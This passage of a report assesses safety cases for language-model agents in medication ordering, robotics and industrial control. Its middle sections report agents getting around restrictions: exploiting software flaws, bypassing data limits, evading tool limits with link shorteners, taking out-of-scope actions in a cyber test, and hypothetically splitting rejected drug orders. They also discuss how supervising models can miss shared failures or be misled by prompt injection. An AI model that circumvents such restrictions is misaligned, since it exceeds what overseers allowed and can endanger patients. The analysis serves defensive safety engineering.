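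Reviewers linked no serious harm to the assistant. With about 4,700 patients in the AI group, the true rate of such harm could still be about 6 in 10,000, and Agweyu and colleagues acknowledge that the trial was too small to detect rare harms. A configuration error also briefly gave some officers in the comparison group access to the AI, a kind of mistake that a permissions test should find.

Other studies suggest that language models can improve clinicians' accuracy but also mislead them. Ong, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Large language model as clinical decision support system augments medication safety*, studied drug errors in 16 specialties. According to *Locally Deployed Large Language Models for AI-Assisted Outpatient Prescription Review*, a physician and a model together caught significantly more errors than either alone. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead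 to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians each answered 16 questions about skin conditions with help from a model, some of whose answers and citations were deliberately wrong. As the title indicates, the physicians became more accurate overall but also relied on the model when they shouldn't have, so showing a source next to each answer doesn't remove automation bias.

*Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (Sivanathan, Nageswaran and colleagues, 2026) argues that language models are not yet safe for autonomous clinical decision support. Several of the researchers work for a company, Atman Labs. The Kenyan trial doesn't contradict their argument, because clinicians made all the decisions in that trial.

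### Agents that work around a restriction

When an action is blocked, language-model agents sometimes find another route, which narrow systems rarely do. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases on real websites, some of them run by US government agencies. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form it should not have, bypassed restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to evade the limits of its own web tool. Anthropic considered the real-world impact minimal. Southern (2026), in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, reports that the company cut off live web access for its internal evaluations.

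In a more serious case, the UK AI Security Institute asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) states that in 9 of 43 runs (21%), the model took actions beyond the test's scope that affected real people and organisations. This rate isn't an estimate for a hospital, because the test was a hacking exercise with internet access deliberately on and the model's usual cyber safeguards off.

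The medication agent's hazard analysis should include attempts to work around a rejected order. If the order system rejects 8 grams of paracetamol and returns an error message, the agent might split the order in two, or enter it under a brand name that the rule doesn't recognise. The rule therefore has to count the total of each ingredient across orders. A rejected order should also end the task and call a pharmacist, so that the agent can't keep trying. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a similar design in Anthropic's own tests, where a classifier that detects an attempt to escape the test environment blocks the action before the tool runs, ends the task and alerts a person.

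In the four break-ins that Anthropic found in its logs, Claude had been told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the real internet. A hospital could make the same mistake by connecting a training system to the live pharmacy. Telling the agent that the patients are fictional would then increase the danger. The training system should have no connection through which an order could reach a real patient.

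### One model supervising another

ARPA-H, a US agency that funds health research, is paying for a much more ambitious medication agent. It announced the programme, ADVOCATE, on 13 January 2026 (American Hospital Association, 2026). The programme is for patients who have heart failure or have had a heart attack. ARPA-H's *ADVOCATE* describes agents that adjust medications, appointments, diet and exercise by themselves, with a supervisory AI to monitor them in use. The agency also acknowledges there that no clear way exists to ensure that clinical agents work safely and consistently at scale.

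The funded teams take different approaches. According to ARPA-H, Updoc separates the model that talks to the patient from clinician-written rules that check every proposed action before it happens. Stanford University is building the supervisor, which picks out unusual cases, screens them against rules, and then passes some to a second AI agent that investigates in depth and gives reasons for each finding.

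A supervising model might catch problems that no rule covers, such as the agent ignoring a patient who feels dizzy.

A second model that supervises the agent may have the same weaknesses as the agent, which could lead to common-cause failures. Suppose the agent makes a mistake in 2% of orders. If the supervisor catches 90% of mistakes of every kind, 0.2% of orders would be wrong after its check. But if half the mistakes come from a misunderstanding that both models share, and the supervisor catches none of those and 90% of the rest, 1.1% would be wrong. A hidden instruction in a patient's letter could also mislead both models if both read the letter.

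An agent and its supervisor may make the same mistakes if both use language models from the same supplier. This risk is realistic. In ARPA-H's *ADVOCATE Teaming Profiles*, where organisations advertised for partners, one supplier offered its models for both the patient's agent and the supervisor. Using two suppliers would help, but language models from different companies also tend to make the same mistakes.

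A supervisor can also do harm by overruling correct actions. In *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026), language models supervised a separate neural network that controlled a robot arm. The pair did worse than the network alone, although the best supervisors came close to matching it and helped with tasks it couldn't do by itself.

Updoc's arrangement seems to protect better than a supervising model against any hazard that clinicians can write down, but a supervising model is worth adding for other hazards. The safety case shouldn't assume that the supervisor's errors are independent of the agent's. The developers should insert several hundred known mistakes, including some the agent has made, and count how many the supervisor misses and how many good orders it blocks.

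ARPA-H has hired the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory as an independent evaluator, and Kaiser Permanente plans silent and randomised trials. The developers must apply for FDA authorisation within 24 months of their contracts. When ARPA-H was inviting proposals, Fierce Healthcare's *The Trump administration is creating clinical AI agents* noted that the FDA had approved only predictive AI, so there was no precedent for approving an agent that generates text.

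### Language models controlling robots

Berman and colleagues reported in July 2026 that language models mostly failed tests in which they had to control a robot's joints directly. The best model completed 5.5% of kitchen tasks when it chose each arm movement itself. Models did better when they gave general commands to another network that handled the movements.

Results have improved quickly since. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) gave models a simulated humanoid, five practice attempts at each of ten tasks, then ten scored attempts in new scenes. GPT-6.2 Astra did best and never failed at playing a toy piano, using an abacus or fitting a part on a conveyor. But all the models together got only five dishes into a dishwasher in 90 attempts, and none finished with any laundry in the washing machine.

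Tests on real robots give lower figures. *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 量子位, reports that the robotics company XDOF had GPT-6.2 Astra operate two-armed robots. On the hardest tasks in another test, each success took about 30 minutes and cost $115, according to *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) from Playground, a company that ranks robot models.

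| Test in November 2026 | Best language model's success rate |
|---|---|
| Simulated humanoid, ten tasks | 61 of 100 attempts |
| Real two-armed robots, 16 tasks | 41.2%, up from 19.6% for a model two months older |
| Real robots, hardest tasks | About 10% |

These are measures of usefulness. A robot could drop a shirt without hurting anyone, or load every dish and still hit a child who walks past. None of the ten humanoid tasks was about avoiding people. XDOF's staff also recorded collisions, which are more relevant to safety.

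Speed is a more basic problem. Berman and colleagues estimated that controlling a legged robot's balance in real time takes about 83 commands a second, but the models they tested produced one every 2.5 to 5 seconds. If a person and a robot approach each other at a combined 2.6 metres per second, the gap between them shrinks by 6.5 metres in 2.5 seconds. A factory therefore needs a scanner and a safety-rated stop that work without the language model, however good the model becomes at household tasks.

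Fast improvement in models is a hazard when safety depends on what an agent cannot do. Before GPT-6.2 Astra, models had failed in all 143 valid attempts to unfold a T-shirt on XDOF's test. A factory that relies on its robot being unable to open a chemical cupboard might find that the next model can, so it should lock the cupboard.

### The guidance on industrial control

*Operational technology* is the equipment and software that run physical processes, such as the valves in a water treatment plant. CISA and its partners say in the December 2025 guidance that language models "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions in operational technology. They point out that a model can generate a false but plausible reading or recommendation.

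They suggest that language models are better suited to a company's business systems, perhaps working on data exported from the plant without a permanent connection back in. Owners should limit AI's active control of equipment unless a person is involved, and set thresholds at which the plant returns to ordinary automation or manual control. Owners should also ask suppliers to disclose signs that a product can give improper advice, and to let the operator switch AI features off.

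Under this guidance, if a model read a water plant's maintenance records and suggested running a pump at a lower pressure, an engineer would consider the suggestion and enter any change. The existing pressure limits would still apply.

The guidance may already be dated, since models have improved greatly in a year. That improvement weakens its argument about invented facts, but not its arguments about prompt injection and behaviour that engineers can't trace. Its reliance on people is a bigger weakness, because the guidance warns that operators can lose their manual skills and that problems can escalate before anyone notices.

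### What carries over from narrower systems

Protections outside the agent need almost no change when the agent is built on a language model, because they don't depend on how the agent works. A dose limit or a laser scanner does the same job whether the command comes from a small neural network or a language model. The statistics for estimating rare failures also still apply, as long as the test cases resemble real use and the agent's version stays the same.

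Methods for assuring training data mostly don't apply to agents built on language models, because a hospital that rents a model usually can't inspect the data. It has to rely more on its own tests and on tight permissions. Success at one task is also weaker evidence about the next than it is for a narrower system such as a road-sign detector, which can only be wrong about signs. An agent that renews prescriptions well might handle a cancelled order badly, so each new tool needs its own hazard analysis and period of supervised use.
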